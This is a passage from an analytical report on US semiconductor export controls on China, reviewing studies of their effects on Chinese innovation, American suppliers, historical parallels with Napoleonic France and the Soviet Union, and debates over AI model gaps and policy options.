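Liu and colleagues, whose study of a 2007 US rule was discussed earlier, had an unusually good comparison group. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but BIS removed 18 after public comments and a review. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only goods in the categories BIS removed.

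Imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries combined. Other foreign suppliers therefore made up only part of the loss. The large increases in research spending and patenting came mostly from private companies.

The two groups were not fully comparable, because BIS was more likely to remove goods with little military use or many foreign suppliers. When companies were matched more closely, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in patents was.

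Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of restricted goods rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base: from about two to about nine a year per 100 suppliers. The researchers identified these suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule, so the sample would omit any supplier that had tried to replace an American product and gone bankrupt before then.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. They identified 182 restricted companies in a worldwide patent database and compared those that BIS added between 2013 and 2019 with similar Chinese companies. The listed companies' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents.

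The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Engineers can try to replace a component lost to a product ban, but a listing can also end a research partnership, which is harder to replace. The decline was smaller in fields where China was already close to the United States, as one would expect if Chinese colleagues could replace the American inventors.

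A restricted company also has reasons to file fewer patents even if it is inventing as much as before. Patents are public, so they can reveal its progress to BIS, and foreign patents are less useful once it has lost foreign customers. But a company can also file more patents to please officials who hand out subsidies.

The two studies agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in fields that supply technology to restricted fields. If that pattern holds for chips, Chinese toolmakers and materials companies would gain more from the controls than the chipmakers that buy from them.

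Two other studies support the view that restrictions increase innovation. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, used a matched comparison and found a positive effect. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more research and more patent applications at companies on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. But several of these studies use the same list and many of the same companies, so their findings are not independent.

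The trade war may also have affected the results. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found that US tariffs on Chinese exports reduced research spending by 15.4 percent, while sanctions had no significant effect. A study that did not separate tariffs from sanctions could easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

| Study | Restricted group | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods under the 2007 rule | Patents up 41.3 percent |
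| Hu and colleagues | Entity List companies on stock exchanges | Research intensity up 16.58 percent |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List companies on stock exchanges | Research spending unchanged; subsidies up about 23 percent |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List companies with patents | Patents down 9.9 percent |

### American suppliers and their replacements

The controls also affect the companies that sell to China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the New York Fed study described earlier, tracks American suppliers for three years before and after BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers. It compares them with suppliers of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China.

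The affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. They did not make up for these losses with customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

Suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to the market in the 20 days after an export control announcement. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, and the total was $130 billion. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent, although investment in buildings and equipment held up.

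Data on who supplies whom come largely from company filings and news reports, and a supplier has less reason to publicize its Chinese customers once BIS has restricted one of them. Kharon found Chinese companies hiding their main customers, apparently for similar reasons, so some relationships that seem to have ended may have continued in secret.

Lost sales could leave American and allied companies with less money for research. CSIS examined about 30 leading chip companies in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024) and found no clear sign that the controls had reduced innovation outside China. Two years is a short time for such a test. The AI boom was also raising demand for chips in the same period, so Nvidia could lose Chinese sales and still have far more to spend on research than before.

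Restricted Chinese companies replaced their lost partners more easily. Crosignani and colleagues found that these companies' total number of suppliers did not change significantly, because new Chinese suppliers replaced American ones. Foreign companies outside the United States that already sold to the restricted companies also gained revenue, especially those in countries that are U.S. allies. These data do not measure the quality of the replacement suppliers' products.

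### Did state support soften the blow?

The restrictions still seem to hurt many of their targets. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied 149 restricted companies for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Revenue fell by 58 percent and employment by 33 percent relative to similar companies. Solvency, the ability to pay debts, did not change significantly.

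Companies that stay solvent after losing more than half their revenue may be getting help. The assets of electronics and computer companies in the sample did not fall significantly, and Albertson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that state support or easier access to loans may have protected these companies. The sample includes only companies that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after the listing, so it leaves out those that collapsed quickly.

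The average restricted company in the sample had only about 640 employees, so the study is a poor guide to SMIC or Huawei. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant fall in income at the larger companies they studied. Size could explain the difference in results, since big companies have more products, cash and government connections.

Other economists have studied how subsidies affect productivity, without looking at export controls. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examined companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and the recipients' productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research and new equipment had no positive link to productivity growth, though subsidised companies employed more people.

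Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao reached a similar conclusion for the whole economy in *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper. They estimated that industrial policy costs China about 4 percent of its national income a year and lowers overall productivity by about 1.2 percent by moving workers and capital to less productive uses. The OECD's finding of no significant productivity gain is consistent with both papers.

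But a subsidy can lower productivity and still weaken the controls. Support for SMIC's 7 nm production probably looks like waste in these statistics, even though the chips replace ones that the United States withholds. A government that wants a secure supply may be willing to pay for them.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) found in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that China's chip subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. Their preliminary estimates also suggest that chipmakers learn less from their own production than people commonly believe, and that much knowledge crosses borders through licensing, joint research and work with foreign customers.

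If they are right, subsidies for production volume will produce less progress than in the more optimistic learning-curve example, and controls that cut Chinese foundries off from foreign partners will do more damage than the number of lost machines suggests. The same study gives some reason to doubt that this isolation will last, because companies often have good commercial reasons to share what they know.

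None of this directly measures how much Chinese support has weakened the controls. To measure that, an economist would ideally compare two similar groups of restricted chipmakers, only one of which received state money, for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. Beijing tends to support the companies it considers most important, so this comparison may never be possible.

### French cotton under Napoleon

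The best historical evidence that cutting off trade can build an industry comes from *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), by Réka Juhász, one of the economists behind the chip study. It examines cotton spinning in France during the Napoleonic Wars. Britain led the world in mechanised spinning, and French mills struggled to compete with its cheap yarn. War disrupted trade from 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon closed the continent's ports to British goods.

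Smugglers kept bringing British yarn into France during the Napoleonic blockade, but they had to take long detours, which raised the yarn's cost much more in the north than in the south. Juhász could therefore compare French regions under the same government and in the same war. Mechanised spinning grew more in the regions where the cost of trade with Britain rose more. Those regions still had more spinning decades after the wars ended, and for a long time they also had higher industrial output per person.

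This is stronger evidence than a comparison of national trends, because smuggling routes had little to do with which regions were ready to industrialise. It supports the protected-market argument for a technology that local firms can build. It doesn't show that France as a whole gained, since buyers paid more for cotton during the blockade.

Martín Espejo compares Napoleon's blockade with today's US controls and writes that the blockade built the industries it was "meant to starve". The comparison is loose, because Napoleon was trying to starve British exporters and the industries that grew were on his own side. Beijing's refusal to let in Nvidia's H200 is a closer modern equivalent.

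Washington's policy is more like a British law of the same period that banned the export of spinning machines. Britain also restricted the emigration of skilled workers. French manufacturers still obtained machines and designs, often with help from British mechanics who had crossed the Channel. Once they had a working machine, good carpenters and metalworkers could make more, whereas an EUV machine is much harder to copy.

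### Western controls on Soviet computing

People who expect the controls to succeed often point to the Soviet Union. From about 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions through a committee called CoCom, which limited sales of computers and other strategic goods to communist countries. Soviet computing remained behind the West's until the Soviet Union collapsed.

Soviet planners relied heavily on copying. In the late 1960s they decided to base their main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had come out in 1964. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/360's successor. Soviet chip designers later also copied Intel processors. Copying can save years of research, but in a fast-moving industry the original manufacturer keeps improving its products in the meantime.

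Smuggling did not close the gap. In 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union through South Africa. Other machines got through, but a few smuggled computers could not supply a whole economy or replace the engineers and spare parts that normally came with such machines.

East Germany spent heavily on microelectronics in the 1980s, but this did not close the gap either. It presented its own one-megabit memory chip in 1988 but never made it in large numbers. Japanese companies had by then been selling theirs for some time.

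It is hard to say how much of this failure CoCom caused. Soviet factories answered to planners instead of customers, secrecy kept engineers apart, and there was little civilian demand. Martín Espejo, drawing on Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022), attributes the failure to the lack of a large home market and commercial demand. All of these problems would have existed without export controls, and there was no similar communist economy outside the controls for comparison.

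| | France under the blockade | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home market | Millions of ordinary buyers of cotton | Mainly the military and state organisations | Large private AI, phone and car companies |
| Foreign tools | Illegal to export, but fairly easy to copy | Restricted; some smuggled or stolen | Large legal purchases of older tools; no known complete EUV machine |
| Distance from the frontier | Behind, but local workshops could build the machines | Years behind a fast-moving industry | 3 to 10 years behind TSMC, by experts' estimates |

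China's home market resembles France's much more than the Soviet Union's. Alibaba and DeepSeek have to compete for users, so they complain about bad chips and pay well for good ones. That gives Chinese chip designers the feedback and revenue that Soviet designers lacked. State purchasing mandates could weaken this advantage if they guarantee sales for chips that nobody would otherwise buy.

China also has far better access to foreign tools than the Soviet Union had. Its chipmakers have legally bought foreign machines for years, and many of its engineers trained at the companies they now compete with. The Soviet experience would be a better guide if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan also cut off older machines and repairs. Even then, China would keep the thousands of machines already installed.

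China's distance from the frontier varies by product. Chinese companies already sell many of the etching and deposition tools used at home, so protection could help them much as it helped French spinners. In EUV lithography, China is trying to copy a machine that ASML is still improving. This is closer to the problem Soviet engineers faced, although they had fewer former employees of the leading company to help them.

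## How analysts weigh the evidence

Analysts mostly accept the same facts about China's plans, money and chips, but they disagree about what China would have done without the controls and what counts as success.

### Would China have replaced foreign products anyway?

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS think the controls made companies want domestic chips, which decades of official pressure had failed to do. Companies that used foreign chips now had to consider that Washington might cut them off, which gave them their own reason to try Chinese suppliers.

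*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, argues that without the US controls, Chinese foundries competing at advanced nodes would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic chipmaking tools. It rejects the common view that China "has always aggressively pursued self-reliance". An industry insider quoted in the essay calls the switch to domestic tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

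Gregory Allen disagrees in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 study of the equipment industry. China's 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in chips, and a 2015 roadmap set market-share targets with deadlines for domestic tools. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls. Allen also points out that Chinese companies now dominate production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although Washington put no export controls on those machines. He concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does.

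The Naura example is weaker than it looks, because state support in 2021 may have been partly a response to American pressure. By then the US government had already cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List. Allen himself writes that the ZTE case alarmed Chinese leaders in 2018. In 2019 YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to the company yet. More than 800 people worked on this full time.

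The documents from 2006 and 2015 are better evidence because they came before that pressure. But they show what the government wanted, while Shivakumar and colleagues describe what companies bought. Both accounts could be right if Beijing paid for much of the supply and the controls created much of the demand.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, or about 2.7 points a year, according to the House Select Committee. At that rate it would have reached about 19 percent in 2025, but Shivakumar and colleagues put it at 35 percent. The 16-point difference could be due to the controls, officials' demands that new plants use Chinese equipment, or different ways of counting. Allen's estimate for 2023, for example, is 9.6 percent, compared with the committee's 14 percent.

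Allen also separates the desire to replace foreign tools from the ability to do it. The 2022 controls may have increased the desire, but they also stopped Chinese toolmakers from legally buying American parts and expert help. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very rapidly before the controls and somewhat more slowly after 2021, so the controls don't seem to have caused the boom. But fast growth is easier from a small base, and chipmakers stockpiling foreign tools may have put off buying Chinese ones.

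Some of this argument confuses what China would have done if the United States had never imposed controls with what it would do if the United States lifted them now. Allen concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools. The H200 episode supports this conclusion, since Washington reopened sales and Beijing kept most of the chips out. But it doesn't show what Beijing would have done without any earlier restrictions. After years of changing rules, Chinese officials had good reason to distrust an offer they might once have accepted. The controls could have started much of the substitution even if lifting them would no longer stop it.

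In Allen's thought experiment, the United States offers to sell nuclear submarines freely, and China buys them, copies them and keeps funding its own shipyards. This is persuasive about the government's intentions but less so about chips, because only governments buy nuclear submarines, while most advanced chips go to companies that would rather have the best product.

### Higher costs and borrowed time

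James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the chip controls still work despite smuggling. He said they impose a "large differential cost" on Chinese AI development.

If an American and a Chinese developer each spend $1 billion on chips, and the Chinese developer pays three times as much for the same computing power, it gets a third as much computing power and needs another $2 billion to catch up. Beijing could easily give one company that money, but it would have more trouble doing so for ten companies every year. The extra money might also only raise the price of smuggled chips, because their supply is limited.

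The best reply to Sanders is that Chinese developers have learned to manage with less computing power, as DeepSeek did in 2025. Sanders partly accepts this, but says that while the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability falls over time, more and more is needed to advance the frontier. China would therefore keep catching up with what American models could do some months earlier, without taking the lead.

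Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, says in the same article that the controls buy time. If so, their value depends on how the United States and its allies use that time, and BIS has no influence over most of what they do with it.

### A permanent fast follower?

Kennedy calls advanced semiconductors a "disruptive failure" of Chinese policy. China's spending has disrupted the global industry, but the country remains far behind in its most valuable parts. Kennedy agrees with Jimmy Goodrich, an analyst at RAND, that China will probably be a "fast-follower" for the foreseeable future. China has done best in industries with moderate technical barriers, such as electric cars, where companies can improve their products gradually while selling them in huge numbers. In advanced chips, the leading foreign companies guard their technology closely and keep improving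 it.

Kennedy also writes that China's progress is "a direct result of U.S. pressure since 2018". So he largely agrees with Shivakumar and colleagues about what caused the progress, but he is less impressed by it.

A Chinese industry source told Kennedy that people once could not even compare the two countries' chip industries but now argue about how many years or months separate them, which counts against his conclusion. The label "fast follower" also covers very different situations, since a country can be three months behind in AI models and more than a decade behind in lithography. If Washington aims to keep a particular capability out of Chinese hands, a short delay does not achieve that.

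### Beijing or the cities?

Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, argues that competition between local governments has mattered more to China's progress than the Big Fund. Analysts who treat China as a single actor may therefore be missing the main reason for that progress. Superiors judge local officials on their area's economic performance, so cities subsidise their own chip companies even when another city has better ones. This wastes money, but it also gives buyers several cheap suppliers and forces those suppliers to cut costs. The central government can then back the most successful companies. CXMT emerged this way in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan, and Shenzhen is now backing SiCarrier.

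Those are the survivors, however, and Wuhan Hongxin, which also had local backing, collapsed before it made a commercial chip. To test Ho's theory fairly, analysts would need to count the failures and judge whether a central programme with the same money would have done better.

*Innovation under Pressure* also describes a more centralised system than Ho does. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and the NDRC support Huawei as the leader of roughly 2,000 companies, and central authorities have pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity. MIIT and the Big Fund, which support a wider range of firms, worry that Huawei has too much influence. Competition between cities may explain China's success in memory better than it explains the current push for AI processors and lithography.

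If Ho is right, putting one city's champion on the Entity List may send its customers to another city's champion. Investigators have fewer relationships to trace if Huawei coordinates most of the important work, but Huawei also has more reason to hide them.

### Companies with something to gain

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe his position in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026). ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) adds that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of products. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the April 2025 restrictions on its H20 chip.

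Nvidia would profit directly from looser rules, and ITIF receives funding from technology companies. That doesn't make them wrong, but recent events have weakened their arguments that sales keep China dependent on American technology and that the revenue funds research. Beijing refused most H200s when it could have bought them, so it seems unwilling to become dependent. Nvidia has also grown enormously without much Chinese revenue. The research argument is stronger for toolmakers, since the five largest got 39 percent of their revenue from China in 2024.

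Supporters of tight controls have interests as well. Anthropic, one of the most prominent, is an AI company whose Chinese competitors are held back by the controls. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies believe the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power before AI systems can build their own successors. If that step gives the leader a decisive advantage, delaying China by even a few months could matter a great deal. If AI's effects come gradually, as Huang expects, lost sales and faster Chinese substitution matter more. The disagreement is about the future of AI, so export data can't settle it.

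Chinese commentators have reasons to play down the controls, especially in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, so their concessions are more informative than their confident claims. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck, and that the high cost of large training clusters helps explain the gap in AI models. He thinks China can match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, said a long halt in H200 supplies could speed up the move to domestic chips, which is close to what Shivakumar and colleagues argue.

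### Different measures of success

Analysts can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the controls are working.

| Yardstick | Success means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches stopped | Fewer restricted goods reach China illegally | Legal purchases and domestic substitutes |
| Chips produced | Chinese factories make fewer or weaker AI chips | Imported, smuggled and rented chips |
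| Total computing power | The American lead grows | How efficiently developers use their chips |
| Quality of AI models | Chinese models fall further behind | What developers learned from American models |
| Military use | China's forces gain less from AI | Economic and civilian effects |

The controls look most successful when analysts compare hardware. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei is even further behind in total output, which Epoch AI estimates at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's for 2026.

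CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* favours judging the controls together with American efforts to build more computing power, using the absolute gap between the two countries rather than the ratio. If the United States has 60 units of computing power and China has 10, the gap is 50 and the ratio is 6 to 1. If both countries double their totals, the gap grows to 100 but the ratio stays the same. American companies can also widen the gap by building data centres at home, even if BIS blocks no further shipments.

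Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that the usual focus on chips, frontier models and cloud computing overstates US strength and hides areas where China is stronger.

Military use is the official justification for many of the controls, and their effect on it is the hardest to measure. Kennedy finds that commercial companies have probably helped China's military with AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones, but that the wider effort to use civilian technology has probably not improved its weapons much, partly because the army and private companies distrust each other. Slow military progress would therefore be weak evidence that export controls worked. The tenders described earlier were for only a handful of processors, which suggests that the military may need few chips. If so, controls could greatly reduce China's total computing power without affecting a weapons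 laboratory.

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports that critics of broad controls complain that nobody has clearly defined or measured the security gains. Supporters could reasonably answer that the controls are meant to prevent future Chinese military gains, which can't appear in today's data. But that makes the claim very hard to test.

### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

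Recent comparisons of AI models make the controls look much less effective. Stanford University's annual AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best US and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

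Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 97 percent of a test correctly and another answers 95 percent, their scores differ by about 2 percent, but the weaker model makes two thirds more errors. Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum.

Measuring the gap in time avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, while Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy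 as many American chips as it can afford, so a model's distance from the frontier depends on more than access to chips.

A lag of three to seven months is surprisingly short given the difference in computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year, a developer with a sixth of the leader's computing power would need about 20 months to reach the leader's current level. National totals probably overstate the gap between individual developers, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among competing laboratories.

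Chinese developers also train their models on the output of more capable American ones, a technique known as distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. To the extent that distillation explains why Chinese models lag only slightly behind American ones, their quality isn't evidence that Chinese chips are adequate or that the chip controls have failed.

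In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation and said the new BIS rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

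These reports are good evidence that leading Chinese developers still depend on American chips abroad, but weaker evidence that the new rule has already slowed anyone down. Z.AI was late partly for another reason, and Moonshot was describing a worst case. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and said its new design let it match models around three times its size. If the rule has a large effect, the lag should start to grow during 2027.

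### Checking old forecasts

Commentators who predicted Huawei's collapse were right about the immediate damage but wrong to assume that it would last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that compares today's controls with CoCom's, collects early commentary that called the first Trump administration's sanctions a "lethal blow" and described Huawei as "crippled" or "decimated". Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent in 2021, but by 2024 it had nearly returned to its 2020 peak, and the company was again selling phones with advanced processors.

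A forecast about tools has held up better. Allen cites a September 2024 analysis by the research firm Bernstein, which expected China to beat its Made in China 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen also quotes a 30 percent target from the 2015 roadmap for domestic equipment used at 20 to 14 nm. Shivakumar and colleagues say that domestic tools exceeded a 30 percent target by reaching 35 percent of the market in 2025, but that figure covers tools of every kind, probably mostly for older chips, so it doesn't show that China met the roadmap's target.

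The roadmap also called for China to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025, but the first reports of mass production came in July 2026. Bernstein's doubts were therefore justified for lithography. Nobody has published the figures needed to judge them for other tools.

Several forecasts cannot be checked yet. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to use domestic machines for half its tools, even without state support. Domestic toolmakers' share of the whole market grew by 10 percentage points in 2025, and growth at half that pace would bring it to 50 percent in 2028. Reaching half in every factory, including the most advanced, would be much harder. The claim that factories could do this without state support is also untestable, because officials reportedly already require new plants to buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

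Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a target of more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Rasser told The Cipher Brief that this isn't credible for leading-edge chips but might be achievable for older components and packaging. As with the earlier 70 percent target, whether it is met will depend on what people count.

Kennedy's prediction is easier to test. He wrote in March 2026 that SMIC would not be able to make chips below 7 nm without better lithography machines, but Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process to come close to the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. A teardown could show who is right, although Kennedy might still be right about commercial production if few of the chips worked.

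### What each side would expect to see

| Question | One expectation | The opposite expectation | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Chinese buyers return to foreign chips when Washington allows it? | Yes, if fear of the controls drove them away | No, if Beijing wants self-reliance regardless | Companies wanted H200s, but Beijing kept most out |
| Where do domestic tools spread fastest? | Where controls are tightest | Where the technology is easiest | Much faster in etching and deposition than in lithography |
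| Does America's lead in computing power grow? | Yes, if leaky controls still raise China's costs | No, if smuggling, renting and domestic chips make up the loss | Huawei is losing ground to Nvidia; the total is less certain |
| Can SMIC move well beyond 7 nm without EUV? | No, if China remains a follower | Yes, if money and practice are enough | Slightly denser chips than TSMC's improved 7 nm process, with poor yields |
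| Where do leading companies come from? | Many competing cities | A network that Beijing and Huawei direct | Cities for memory; increasingly Huawei for AI chips |

The pattern in tools favours Allen's view but does not settle the question, because Washington places its tightest restrictions on the hardest technologies. The H200 evidence is more mixed, since the companies behaved as Shivakumar and colleagues would expect of buyers who prefer the best product, while the government behaved as Allen would expect.

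### What analysts would change

The main proposals address different problems, and state support limits each of them in its own way.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closer alignment with allies | Foreign companies replace American suppliers | Allies would have to give up large sales |
| Controls on components | Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts | Parts are easier to smuggle than whole machines |
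| Ownership rules | Listed companies buy through subsidiaries | City governments can own sister companies |
| More enforcement staff | BIS has more leads than it can investigate | Substitution breaks no rule |
| Investment at home | The United States could lose its technical lead | Results take years |

Allen offers some of the best evidence for aligning controls with allies. He compared American toolmakers' sales in China with the value of US chipmaking tool exports there. The ratio of sales to exports rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024 because the companies increasingly supplied Chinese customers from factories in other countries. Industry sources told him much of this began as a legal way to avoid rules that applied only to exports from the United States. Allen warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. Shivakumar and colleagues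 might reply that stricter controls would give Chinese buyers even more reason to switch suppliers.

Sanders thinks the most important step is to strengthen and fully enforce the controls on chipmaking equipment. Component controls would extend these restrictions to the parts that Chinese toolmakers need, and could be powerful where very few companies make a part or a supporting machine. *Innovation under Pressure* gives the example of the machines that write patterns onto EUV masks, where an Austrian and a Japanese firm lead and no Chinese supplier is known to have a comparable product. But small parts can travel through second-hand dealers, as some reportedly did for the Shenzhen EUV prototype, so BIS would need more investigators to enforce component controls.

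American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists purchases through subsidiaries and affiliates among the main ways around the controls, and says enforcement agencies can't track AI chips at scale. Ownership rules would help with the subsidiaries and affiliates. Sanders says technology to verify a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. It could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that a Chinese company was using the chip remotely while it stayed in Malaysia, so staff would still have to investigate the customer.

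In an earlier article for CSIS, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell called export controls "at best a short-term palliative" and asked for much more public investment in American chip research and engineers. Kennedy recommends "calibrated coupling", which combines support for American technology with limits on ties to China that vary by industry. These approaches don't depend on catching smugglers, but they also wouldn't reduce China's access to chips in the next few years, so anyone who thinks those years are decisive will find them poor substitutes for export controls.

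Goujon and Reynolds at Rhodium Group estimate how enforcement and Chinese industrial policy could interact. In one scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud firms. In the other, Washington strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

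| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Assuming American computing power is the same in every case, strict enforcement would reduce Chinese companies' computing power by about 70 percent if China's domestic chip production is weak, but by only 40 percent if it is strong. These are forecasts, and the strict scenario also includes tighter rules, so the reductions aren't due to enforcement alone. The forecasts still suggest that successful subsidies would make each additional inspector less valuable. A fivefold American lead in 2030 could result from either strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, or deals by Washington and weak Chinese production.
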